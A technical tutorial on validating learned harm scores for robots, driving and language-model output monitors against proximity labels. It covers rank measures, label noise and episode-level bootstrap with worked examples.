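# How to validate learned harm scores against proximity labels

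## What learned harm scores and proximity labels are

A learned harm score is a number that a trained model gives to a state, an action or a piece of text for how dangerous it is. Robots use such scores to avoid falls and collisions, cars use them to warn drivers, and companies that run language models use them to cut off an answer before it turns harmful. The target harm is the harm itself, such as a collision, an injury, or working instructions reaching someone who means to follow them. There are usually too few recorded cases of the target harm to train a model on, so the model is trained on proximity labels instead. These are numbers that record how near a case is to harm in space, in time or in its likely continuations.

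Validating a harm score requires two comparisons. The first compares the scores with the labels on cases the model did not train on. The second, which is easy to skip, compares the labels with the target harm. It is needed because a model can reproduce its labels perfectly and still be worthless if the labels have little to do with anyone getting hurt.

### What a harm score is for

For an agent at a fork between two corridors, the right order is enough. Scores of 0.31 and 0.29 lead to the same choice as scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, build a whole method for driving on this fact. The ideal score of an observation $o$ would be the probability of a collision in the near future, $V(o) = P(C = 1 \mid o)$. They ask much less of the learned score $R$:

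$$V(o_i) > V(o_j) \implies R(o_i) > R(o_j)$$

The training data are pairs of driving moments where it is hard to dispute which is more dangerous, such as a late and an early moment in the run-up to a crash, or a dangerous encounter and an ordinary one. The model's probability that moment $w$ is more dangerous than moment $l$ is $\sigma(R(o_w) - R(o_l))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change the probability. The pairs alone therefore cannot determine how large the scores should be.

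A score's size matters whenever a system compares it with a threshold. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely a robot is to fail after a given action, and they block every action whose estimate exceeds a limit ε. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the right value for some action is 0.3, and the critic outputs 0.05. The robot is then allowed to take that action, even if the critic has ranked every available action correctly. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes a critic that deliberately overestimates the probability of failure to err on the side of caution, which only makes sense when the decision depends on the score's size. Size also matters for text monitors such as the one by Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) in *From Judgment to Interference*, which ends an answer once a set number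 of tokens score above a threshold, and for robot shields such as the one in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), which use risk estimates for predicted future states.

A system can also depend on the size of the harm scores without using a threshold. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) multiply the harm score of the next state by a fixed factor and subtract the result from the reward the agent learns to expect. If all the scores shrink to a tenth of their proper range, so does the difference in penalty between safe and dangerous states, and the agent may take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

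The driving paper describes correctly ordered scores as sufficient for warnings as well as for ranking, but a warning system also needs a cut-off, which somebody has to set by looking at labelled cases. That cut-off is a point on one model's own scale. Retraining the model may shift the scale, and the order of the scores would not reveal the shift.

### Why a proxy stands in for harm

The United States had 1.26 road deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2023, a rate that *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses to explain why crash prediction is so hard. At that rate, a test fleet that covers a million miles should expect roughly 0.013 deaths, too few to validate a harm score. Non-fatal crashes are scarce too. SHRP2, a large American study that recorded ordinary people's driving, captured hundreds of crashes but thousands of near-crashes.

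Harmful text can be just as hard to catch, because a model may produce it too rarely for an ordinary test to find. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model. With greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step and so yields a single fixed answer, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

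Road-safety researchers have long used near misses as a substitute for crashes, which are much rarer. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) describes how researchers measure near misses by how close road users come to each other in time and space. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines two standard measures. Time-to-collision is the time left until two road users collide if neither changes its movement. For example, a car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time-to-collision of three seconds. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a crossing zone and the next one arriving there.

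When proximity stands in for harm, the number loses its fixed meaning. Li, Cao and colleagues find no agreement on which values between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds signify danger, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end without a crash. They conclude that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking relative severity but unreliable for absolute risk. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) likewise cautions that near-miss measures with a threshold identify near misses but do not by themselves estimate how likely a crash is. Because this limit is in the label itself, even a model that learns the label perfectly has not learned a probability of harm.

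Some proxies don't measure proximity. For example, some driving models score how unusual the spacing between vehicles is, given the surrounding traffic. This requires no crash data, but the paper on pairwise comparisons points out that unusual spacing can be safe and common spacing can be dangerous. The discussion below covers labels that do record proximity.

### Labels from space

A spatial label is a hazard density weighted by distance. Let $h(z)$ be 1 if place $z$ holds a hazard and 0 if it does not, let $d(x,z)$ be the distance from the agent's position $x$, and let $w$ be a weight that falls as distance grows:

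$$y(x) = \frac{\sum_z w(d(x,z))\, h(z)}{\sum_z w(d(x,z))}$$

In a corridor of five cells with the agent in the middle, the agent's cell has weight 1, each neighbouring cell ½ and each end cell ¼, so the weights add up to 2.5. One hazard in a neighbouring cell gives a label of 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. Two hazards, one at each end of the corridor, also give (0.25 + 0.25)/2.5 = 0.2. Whether the two situations are equally dangerous depends on where the agent goes next, which the label doesn't include. The label also counts a puddle the same as a lift shaft, unless someone grades $h$ by severity.

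Straight-line distance also treats a hazard behind a wall the same as one in the open. Lipton and colleagues avoid this by counting transitions between states. They define a danger state as one from which the shortest path to a catastrophe takes fewer than a set number of transitions, so a hazard behind a wall counts as far away. This definition requires knowing, or learning, which states each transition connects.

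### Labels from time

A temporal label looks back from the moment of failure. In its commonest form it is a discount factor raised to the power of the steps left. If an episode (one continuous run of the agent) fails at step $T$, then

$$y_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}$$

and every step of a run without failure gets 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state one step before failure has the label 0.9, a state five steps before it 0.59, and a state ten steps before it 0.35.

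Where the outcome is uncertain, the label becomes an average over possible futures. *Recovery RL* (2020) gives the rule in a form that a network can learn step by step, with $c_t = 1$ in a state that violates the safety constraint and $c_t = 0$ elsewhere:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\right]$$

Each episode ends at its first violation, so applying the rule backwards from there gives exactly $\gamma$ to the power of the number of steps left. Srinivasan and colleagues fit the same quantity with squared error and describe it as an estimate of the true probability of failure, which is correct only if the discount is 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, and half of the runs from some state fail after three steps while the other half never fail. The label is 0.5 × 0.729, or 0.36. A state from which failure is certain but between nine and ten steps away gets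 the same label. The discount combines how likely failure is with how soon it comes, and the label alone does not determine either one.

The average also depends on what the agent does afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues considered training the critic on everything the agent had done, including its early random behaviour. A cautious action would then look unsafe, because reckless ones followed it in the data. They instead computed the label under a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that the critic already restrains.

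A blunter temporal label marks a window before the failure. Lipton and colleagues give 1 to a fixed number of states before a catastrophe and 0 to the earlier ones. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026), on a robot that steers through blood vessels, has a window of 20 control steps. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) compares four schemes for robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions, among them a window around the onset of failure and a label of 1 for the entire failed run. In *ReAP* (2026) the label climbs in a straight line from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at its end, which requires no knowledge of when things went wrong. On a failed run of six states the choices look like this:

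| Steps left before failure | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount of 0.9 per step | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Window of two steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight ramp | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Whole run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The labels put the states within a run in the same order, apart from ties, but they can disagree when states from different runs are compared. For example, five steps before failure, the ramp label is 0 in a run of six states and 0.95 in a run of a hundred, while the discounted label is 0.59 in both.

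*ActProbe* (2026) directly compares ramps with whole-run labels on three robot benchmarks, keeping everything else equal, and finds that neither is better on all three. The comparison uses AUC, a measure of how well scores separate failed from successful runs. On one benchmark the ramp scored 93.1 and the whole-run label 91.6, while on another the whole-run label scored 98.0 and the ramp 97.9. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the test leaves open whether the label's shape affects their size, though it almost certainly does.

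*ValueFormer* (2026) uses labels that are high for success rather than harm. It applies a discount factor of 0.99 per sampled frame, so the labels change by at most about 1% from one sample to the next. This smoothness suits a model that guides training, but a safety filter needs labels that change suddenly at the moment of the mistake.

All of these labels leave out severity, and most leave out whether anyone can still prevent the harm. Lipton and colleagues found that their method seemed not to help when the window was too short, because it then marked only states from which the catastrophe was inevitable, so the labels were accurate but too late to be useful. The labels also fail to record near misses. If a driver swerves half a second before impact and avoids the crash, the run counts as a success and every step gets 0.

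### Labels from continuations

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the natural state to score is the text so far, called the prefix. Its danger lies in what is likely to come next. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, sample $M$ continuations $\tilde{y}^{(m)}$ of the prefix $y_{\leq t}$, have a second model judge each completed answer, and take the mean:

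$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} O\left(x,\; y_{\leq t} \,\Vert\, \tilde{y}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the user's prompt, the double bar joins the prefix to its continuation, and the judge $O$ returns a number between 0 and 1. Four language models each generate four continuations, sixteen in all. If the judge scores twelve of them 1 and the other four 0, the label is 0.75. If the judge outputs only yes or no, the label is the share of continuations it classifies as harmful.

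The obvious alternative is to copy the verdict on the finished answer back onto every prefix. Kavumba and colleagues object that this would mark openings such as "The" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe answer. The objection is fair for any single label but weaker for a trained model, because "The" opens many safe answers too. A model that fits all those verdicts with squared error is pulled towards their average, which is the quantity the sampled continuations estimate. Copying the verdict amounts to using one continuation per prefix instead of sixteen, so the labels are noisier, but the noise may average out with enough data. That may also be why whole-run labels did so well in the robot test.

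The effect of which language model writes the continuations is harder to remove. Kavumba and colleagues tested their monitor on 813 unsafe answers and counted how often it triggered by the end of the annotated unsafe sentence. With the same monitor design, the rate was 93.8% using labels from Llama 3 8B alone and 85.9% using labels from Qwen2.5 7B alone. A continuation label always depends on the model that writes the continuations, just as a discounted failure label depends on the policy, so the labels are mismatched when the monitor watches a different model.

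The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, uses sampled continuations more narrowly, to find the token at which an answer becomes unsafe. The team treats a prefix as suspect if at least 85% of its continuations are unsafe or controversial. It warns that this can overstate the risk of a harmless prefix, since language models may drift into harmful text whatever the last token was. A second judge therefore assesses the prefix alone, and the unsafe label stands only if both checks agree. The second check makes sense for locating a boundary, but in a forecast it would discard early warnings, because a prefix can be harmless in itself and still lead to harmful text nearly every time.

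These cut-offs also discard information about severity. The Qwen Team's cut-off counts "controversial" answers, whose harmfulness depends on context, the same as unsafe ones. Angell and colleagues use a judge with five grades from 0 to 1 and call an answer harmful from 0.75 upwards, so an answer graded 0.5 counts as not harmful, and one graded 1 counts the same as one graded 0.75. Small samples also miss rare harm. If one continuation in 10,000 is harmful, sixteen samples will all be harmless more than 99.8% of the time, and the label will be 0.

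### Ten states and three models

A small made-up example, which later sections reuse, shows the difference between order and size. Ten states have proximity labels of any kind, with a mean of 0.30 and a variance of 0.098. Three models score the states. COMPRESSED outputs 0.27 plus a tenth of the label, NOISY matches the label in six states but not in states 6 to 9, and CONSTANT outputs 0.30 for every state.

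| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| COMPRESSED | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| NOISY | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| CONSTANT | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The usual summary is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between score and label. For NOISY, the differences are 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6 in states 6 to 9 and zero elsewhere. Their squares add up to 0.80, so the error over the ten states is 0.0800. CONSTANT has an error of 0.098, which is exactly the variance of the labels. For COMPRESSED, each difference is 0.9 times the label's distance from the mean label, so the error is 0.81 × 0.098, or 0.0794. The errors of COMPRESSED and NOISY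 are within one per cent of each other, and both are only modestly better than that of CONSTANT, which has learned only the average label.

COMPRESSED and NOISY behave very differently in use. An agent using COMPRESSED to choose between state 6 (label 0.2) and state 9 (label 0.8) picks state 6, the safer one, and it picks the safer state in every other pair with different labels. An agent using NOISY picks state 9. A monitor that stops the agent wherever the score exceeds 0.5 should, according to the labels, stop it in states 8, 9 and 10. With COMPRESSED, the monitor never stops the agent, because no score rises above 0.35. With NOISY, it stops the agent in states 6, 7 and 10, which makes one hit, two misses and two false alarms.

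The squared error hides this because it adds up different faults. It splits into

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{s} - \bar{y})^2 + \mathrm{var}(s) + \mathrm{var}(y) - 2\,\mathrm{cov}(s,y)$$

where $s$ are the scores, $y$ the labels, the bars mark their means, and the covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. All three models have the right mean, so the first term is zero. For COMPRESSED the rest is 0.00098 + 0.098 − 0.0196: the scores hardly vary, and so can hardly vary along with the labels. For NOISY it is 0.098 + 0.098 − 0.116. These scores vary exactly as much as the labels, being the same ten numbers in a different arrangement, and many of them sit in the wrong place.

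The two models also need different fixes. Subtracting 0.27 from COMPRESSED's scores and multiplying the results by ten recovers every label exactly, with no retraining. No such rescaling can fix NOISY, because it gives 0.2 to both state 5 and state 9, whose labels are 0.2 and 0.8. An engineer who sees only 0.0794 and 0.0800 cannot tell which model needs rescaling and which needs better training. Validation therefore needs one measurement for the order of the scores, another for their size, and a third to catch models like CONSTANT that give every state the same score.

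## Checking the order of the scores with rank correlation

A rank correlation measures how closely the order of the cases by score matches their order by label. It is 1 when the orders agree, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It ignores the size of the scores, so it suits a harm score used only to choose between options. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) uses one for this reason. Its model predicts how badly a learner will do on each candidate training task, and the program that picks the tasks mainly uses these predictions to identify the hardest ones.

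### Four measures of order

Spearman's rho replaces each score and each label with its rank and takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks. Tied cases share the average of the ranks they occupy, so four states with label 0 in places 1 to 4 each get rank 2.5. With $Q_i$ for the rank of score $i$, $R_i$ for the rank of its label, and bars for means,

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (Q_i - \bar{Q})(R_i - \bar{R})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (Q_i - \bar{Q})^2 \; \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}}$$

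Many textbooks and the task-sampling paper give a shortcut, $1 - 6\sum_i (Q_i - R_i)^2 / (N(N^2-1))$, which is correct only when there are no ties. On the ten states, it gives CONSTANT a correlation of 0.54, although a constant score has no order and the full formula is undefined for it.

Kendall's tau-b and Somers' D count pairs of cases instead. Let $n_+$ be the number of pairs that scores and labels put in the same order and $n_-$ the number they put in opposite orders. Let $n_s$ be the number of pairs whose scores differ, and $n_y$ the number whose labels differ. Then

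$$\tau_b = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{\sqrt{n_s\, n_y}} \qquad\qquad D = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n_y}$$

*Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) points out that these measures all have the same numerator and differ in how the denominator treats ties. Somers' D is asymmetric, so the analyst has to specify which column holds the labels.

AUROC, called AUC in the comparison of robot labels above, needs a label with two values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. Chance level is 0.5. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) explains how the measures are related. With a two-valued label, Somers' D equals 2 × AUROC − 1. With a graded label, (D + 1)/2 is the share of pairs with different labels that the scores order correctly, again counting tied scores as half.

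On the ten states, COMPRESSED gets a perfect result on every measure. NOISY is more interesting:

| Measure | COMPRESSED | NOISY, all ten states | NOISY, states 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 1.00 | 0.78 | −0.03 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.08 |
| Somers' D | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.08 |
| AUROC, label above 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| AUROC, label above 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

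States 5 to 10 are the six with any hazard. NOISY scores each of them higher than all four safe states, so it orders those 24 pairs correctly. Among the hazardous states, 13 pairs have different labels, and NOISY orders 5 of them correctly, orders 6 wrongly, and ties 2. Its rho of 0.78 therefore comes from separating hazardous states from safe ones, and it orders the hazardous states no better than chance. Anyone who reports a rank correlation for a harm score should also compute it on only the cases with a label above zero.

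Somers' D is the best default for most proximity labels, because the labels have many ties and the scores have few. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026) uses it for the same combination, graded human ratings and a continuous score. AUROC suits labels that have two values from the start, such as whether a step falls in a window before failure. It is a poor choice for graded labels because they must first be split in two, and the result can depend heavily on where. NOISY's AUROC, for example, is perfect at one cut and mediocre at the other. Tau-b treats both columns alike, which makes sense when neither is the standard, such as when comparing two models' scores.

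Most papers report rho, so it is useful for comparison, but a model can order the most dangerous cases badly with little effect on rho. Walz and colleagues show that, for labels without ties, rho is a rescaled weighted average of the AUROCs at all possible cut-offs, where the cut-off that puts a share $\alpha$ of the cases below it has weight $6\alpha(1-\alpha)$. Cut-offs near the middle therefore count most, and those that single out the most dangerous tenth of the cases, or fewer, together carry less than 3% of the weight.

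Values of different measures are not interchangeable. For two normally distributed quantities with a Pearson correlation of 0.6, rho is 0.58 and Kendall's tau is 0.41, according to the formulas given by Walz and colleagues. Somers' D also tends to fall as the label gets more grades, so the same scores usually get a lower value against a ten-grade label than against a two-grade one. Where the number of grades is arbitrary, Walz and colleagues recommend a variant of rho that depends much less on the grading. It divides the covariance of the ranks by the variance of the label's ranks alone.

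### When most labels are zero

Suppose 80 of 100 cases have label 0 and the other 20 have distinct positive labels. A model that gives every case a different score and correctly orders every pair with different labels still gets a rho of only 0.70 and a tau-b of only 0.60.

Of the 4,950 pairs, 3,160 have two zero labels and the other 1,790 have different labels. The model orders all 1,790 correctly, so Somers' D is 1,790/1,790 = 1. Tau-b is lower because it divides 1,790 by $\sqrt{4950 \times 1790}$, or about 2,977, since the scores differ in all 4,950 pairs. This effectively penalises the model for ranking the 80 safe cases, which the labels leave tied. Rho does the same through the ranks.

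If a share $p$ of a large set of labels is zero and neither the scores nor the remaining labels have ties, the ceiling is $\sqrt{1-p^3}$ for rho and $\sqrt{1-p^2}$ for tau-b:

| Share of zero labels | Highest rho | Highest tau-b | Highest Somers' D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1 |

Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data*, give the maximum rho as $1-p^3$, where $p$ is the share of zeros. With 80% zeros, the maximum is 0.49. Their version of rho is not rescaled for ties. The usual software correlates average ranks, which rescales rho by the spread of those ranks and raises the maximum to the square root of 0.49, or 0.70. A reader who finds a rho of 0.45 in a paper on rare hazards needs to know both the share of zeros and the version of rho before calling it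 weak. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) also makes the point that a small positive rho can reflect a substantial association when the attainable range is narrow.

Rounding the scores also changes the ceiling. Suppose the model's scores for the 80 safe cases are all below 0.005 and the rest are well above. Rounding to two decimals turns all 80 into 0 and raises rho from 0.70 to 1, though the model is no better than before. Ties lower the ceiling very little when they are spread evenly over the range. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score fine-tuned language models by how far their weights have moved towards those of models trained to comply with harmful requests. Their label is the share of harmful examples in the training data, with 19 different shares and ten models at each. Those ties lower the ceiling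 on rho only to 0.999, so their reported correlations of 0.986 to 0.992 are close to the maximum.

Zeros have a worse effect than lowering the ceiling, which is that they hide the order of the hazardous cases. In the example with 100 cases, suppose the model still scores all 20 hazardous cases above all 80 safe ones, but orders the 20 correctly, at random, or backwards:

| Order of the 20 hazardous cases | Rho | Tau-b | Somers' D | Somers' D on the 20 alone |
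|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.699 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Random (average) | 0.687 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Backwards | 0.676 | 0.47 | 0.79 | −1 |

If a model ranks a near-certain collision below a slight risk, its rho falls by 0.023. Somers' D falls more, to 0.79, but most reports would still treat that as a good result. The problem is visible only in the figure calculated from the hazardous cases alone.

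### Pooled and within-episode ranking

Test data usually consist of steps from several episodes. A single correlation over all steps mixes the ability to tell dangerous episodes from safe ones with the ability to tell dangerous moments from safe ones within an episode. An agent needs the second ability to choose its next move.

Suppose a robot makes three runs of four steps each, through an empty hall, an office and a workshop:

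| Run | Labels at steps 1 to 4 | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.00, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.1 throughout | 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11 |
| Office | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.4 throughout | 0.44, 0.43, 0.42, 0.41 |
| Workshop | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.7 throughout | 0.74, 0.73, 0.72, 0.71 |

Score A depends only on which room the robot is in. Its pooled rho is 0.95, but it gives no information about how the danger changes within a run. Within each run, score B falls whenever the danger rises, so its rho there is −1, yet its pooled rho is still 0.79. If a robot in the workshop tried to lower score B, it would walk towards the hazard at every step.

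Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, give the general relation. With many steps per episode, the pooled correlation is approximately

$$\gamma_t \approx \gamma_b \sqrt{I_s I_y} + \gamma_w \sqrt{(1-I_s)(1-I_y)}$$

Here $\gamma_b$ is the rank correlation between the episodes' typical scores and typical labels, and $\gamma_w$ is the rank correlation within episodes. $I_s$ and $I_y$ are the intraclass correlations of the scores and labels. An intraclass correlation is the correlation between two random steps from the same episode, and it is high when steps vary much more between episodes than within them. If $I_s$ and $I_y$ are both 0.9, the between-episode part has a weight of 0.9 and the within-episode part has a weight of 0.1.

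This happens with real scores. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) examines automatic measures of translation quality on data where each source text has translations from many systems. One of the measures is a dummy, included to catch bad evaluation methods. It uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a text the same score. On English-to-German data, its correlation with human ratings was 0.000 within texts, but its pooled Pearson correlation was 0.262, because some texts are harder to translate and the dummy had learned to predict which. The pooled correlation ranked it 13th of 26 measures, ahead of several that use the translation.

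Harm ratings sometimes cannot be pooled across prompts. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had students rank three models' answers to each prompt from least to most harmful, giving any harmless answer a 0. A rating of 1 therefore means the least harmful answer in the set "1, 2, 3" and the most harmful in "0, 0, 1". They conclude that ordinary rank correlation does not apply and use a measure of overlap between ranked lists. But the problem only affects pairs from different prompts, so counting pairs within each prompt would also have worked. Similarly, Bao and colleagues compute their correlations separately for each base model, because their score's scale differs between models.

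Averaging the within-episode correlations is a problem when episodes are short, because short episodes give unstable values. *H2RBench* (2026), a robot benchmark with only four methods to compare per task, pools across tasks for this reason. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) keeps the correlations separate and gives longer runs more weight. A simpler solution for harm scores is to count only pairs of steps from the same episode, add up $n_+ - n_-$ over all episodes, and divide by the total of $n_y$. An episode with two hazardous steps then gets little weight, and one with no hazard gets none. Dilanni and Deutsch do something similar with Pearson correlation. They take the differences between translations of the same text and correlate these over all texts at once.

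A score can also do well at within-episode ranking just by rising with time, without responding to what happens in the run. The discounted failure label rises at every step of a failed run, so a step counter has a perfect rank correlation with it inside every such run. *RoboValue* (2026) describes the same weakness in tests that use successful runs to evaluate models that score a robot's progress. The benchmark therefore adds a test in which progress goes forward and then back, and the score has to follow both changes. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) replaces time order with a graded target that can fall when the robot makes a mistake. An equivalent test for a harm score would use runs in which the agent approaches a hazard and then retreats.

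Another remedy is to compare steps with the same number from different episodes, so that step number can't affect the ranking. *Ties Matter* (2023) lists the corresponding options for translation scores: no grouping, grouping by source text, and grouping by translation system. Each grouping removes a different shortcut, so a harm score that does well both within episodes and at fixed step numbers is hard to explain by either the episode or the step number.

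### A robot monitor with three conflicting figures

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, built a monitor for OpenVLA, a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They ran 100 clean simulated episodes, with normal images, and 100 occluded ones, with a black rectangle over part of the picture. The robot succeeded in 57 of the clean episodes and 17 of the occluded ones. At each step they recorded the activity of one layer of the network, and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether failure was close from that activity. In the test, a step counts as positive if it is at most 15 steps before the logged failure.

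Among the steps of failed occluded runs, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.972 and an AUPRC of 0.352. On clean runs, it gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode. These figures measure different things, so the AUROC can look excellent while the AUPRC looks mediocre and the warnings look frequent enough to be a nuisance.

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged steps that are positive) against recall (the share of positive steps that get flagged). Under a random ranking it equals the share of positive steps, which is probably about 3% here, since a much weaker monitor with an AUROC of 0.585 had an AUPRC of 0.035. In a set of 1,000 steps with 30 positives, a threshold that catches 26 positives and flags 5% of the 970 negatives is consistent with an AUROC of about 0.97. But it flags about 49 negatives, so only about a third of the flagged steps are positive. Unlike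 precision, AUROC doesn't depend on how rare positives are, because it compares positives with negatives at equal weight.

The 3.32 warnings come from other runs and depend mostly on the choice of threshold. Mahato and Ren set it at the 95th percentile of the scores on the same clean runs, so 5% of the steps exceed it however good the monitor is. A warning starts after two such steps in a row and lasts three steps, and warnings were active for 2.63% of the time. That implies runs of roughly 380 steps, with about 19 above the threshold, so the number of warnings depends on how those 19 steps cluster. Some of the warnings may also be correct, because the robot failed in 43 of the 100 clean episodes even without a monitor interfering. A more informative test would set the threshold on separate clean runs so that successful episodes trigger a tolerable number of warnings, and then report how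 many failures the monitor catches at that threshold.

The 0.972 also needs caution. The runs for fitting and testing shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the monitor was fitted on near-copies of its test episodes, and Mahato and Ren present the result as separability in hindsight rather than prediction. With a shaking camera and no refitting, AUROC fell to 0.689. Elapsed time may also have raised the original score. When their software found no specific error in a failed run, it logged the time limit as the moment of failure, and a step counter could identify the last 15 steps before a fixed time limit without any data about the robot. They mention that the monitor may respond to task progress, but their only baseline outside the network's activity is the variation in the robot's actions under small image changes, which has an AUROC of 0.496 and is a much weaker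 comparison than a step counter would have been.

### Noise in the labels

Even a perfect score cannot correlate perfectly with noisy labels. Suppose the recorded label $y$ is a true proximity $t$ plus an error that is unrelated to both $t$ and the score. The reliability $r$ of the label is the share of its variance that comes from $t$. The error adds to the label's variance but not to its covariance with the score, so

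$$\mathrm{corr}(s, y) = \mathrm{corr}(s, t)\,\sqrt{r}$$

With a reliability of 0.64, the highest expected Pearson correlation is √0.64, or 0.8. An observed correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 with the true proximity. The formula is exact for Pearson correlation but only a rough guide for rank measures.

Labels from sampled continuations show how much this can matter. Suppose the true risks of the prefixes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a judge marks each continuation as harmful or not. The true risks have a variance of 1/12, and a label from $M$ independent continuations adds an average noise variance of $1/(6M)$, which gives a reliability of $M/(M+2)$:

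| Continuations per prefix | Reliability | Highest Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The first row also covers labels made by copying a finished answer's verdict back to its prefixes. Such noise makes a perfect model look mediocre in a test, whatever its effect in training, so it makes sense to sample more continuations per prefix for the test set than for the training set.

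You can estimate reliability by labelling a few hundred cases twice, independently, and correlating the two sets of labels. But if the same judge model produced both the training and the test labels, the score may have learned the judge's systematic mistakes. The score's errors are then related to the labels' errors, so the formula no longer holds and the observed correlation can exceed the ceiling it gives.

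### Dependent steps and the bootstrap over episodes

A test set of 2,000 steps sounds large. If the steps come from 10 episodes of 200 steps each, it is much smaller than it looks, because neighbouring steps share the same room, the same hazard and often nearly the same camera image. For the mean of a quantity with intraclass correlation $I$, measured in episodes of $m$ steps, the equivalent number of independent observations is

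$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,I}$$

With $I = 0.3$ this is 2,000/(1 + 199 × 0.3) = 2,000/60.7, or about 33. Adding ten more episodes would double this number, but making the episodes longer would hardly increase it, because its limit with ten episodes is 10/0.3, also about 33.

The formula is for a mean. For a rank correlation, the loss depends on how both the scores and the labels cluster, but the formula still roughly indicates its size. When two continuous quantities are unrelated, the standard error of rho is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.02 for 2,000 independent steps and 0.17 for 33. A rho of 0.2 would therefore be overwhelming evidence of a relationship with 2,000 independent steps, but very weak evidence with 33.

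The bootstrap over episodes avoids having to work out an effective sample size. It imitates the collection of a new test set by drawing whole episodes from the old one:

1. Compute the chosen measure, say Somers' D, on the original test set of $E$ episodes.
2. Draw $E$ episodes at random with replacement. Some will come up twice or more, and others not at all.
3. Put together all the steps of the drawn episodes, including every copy of a repeated one, and compute the measure again. For within-episode measures, treat each copy as a separate episode.
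4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 2,000 times.
5. Sort the results. The values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% are the ends of a 95% interval.

A comparison of two models should compute both rank correlations on the same draws and take the interval of their difference. Comparing two separate intervals ignores the fact that an episode that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other.

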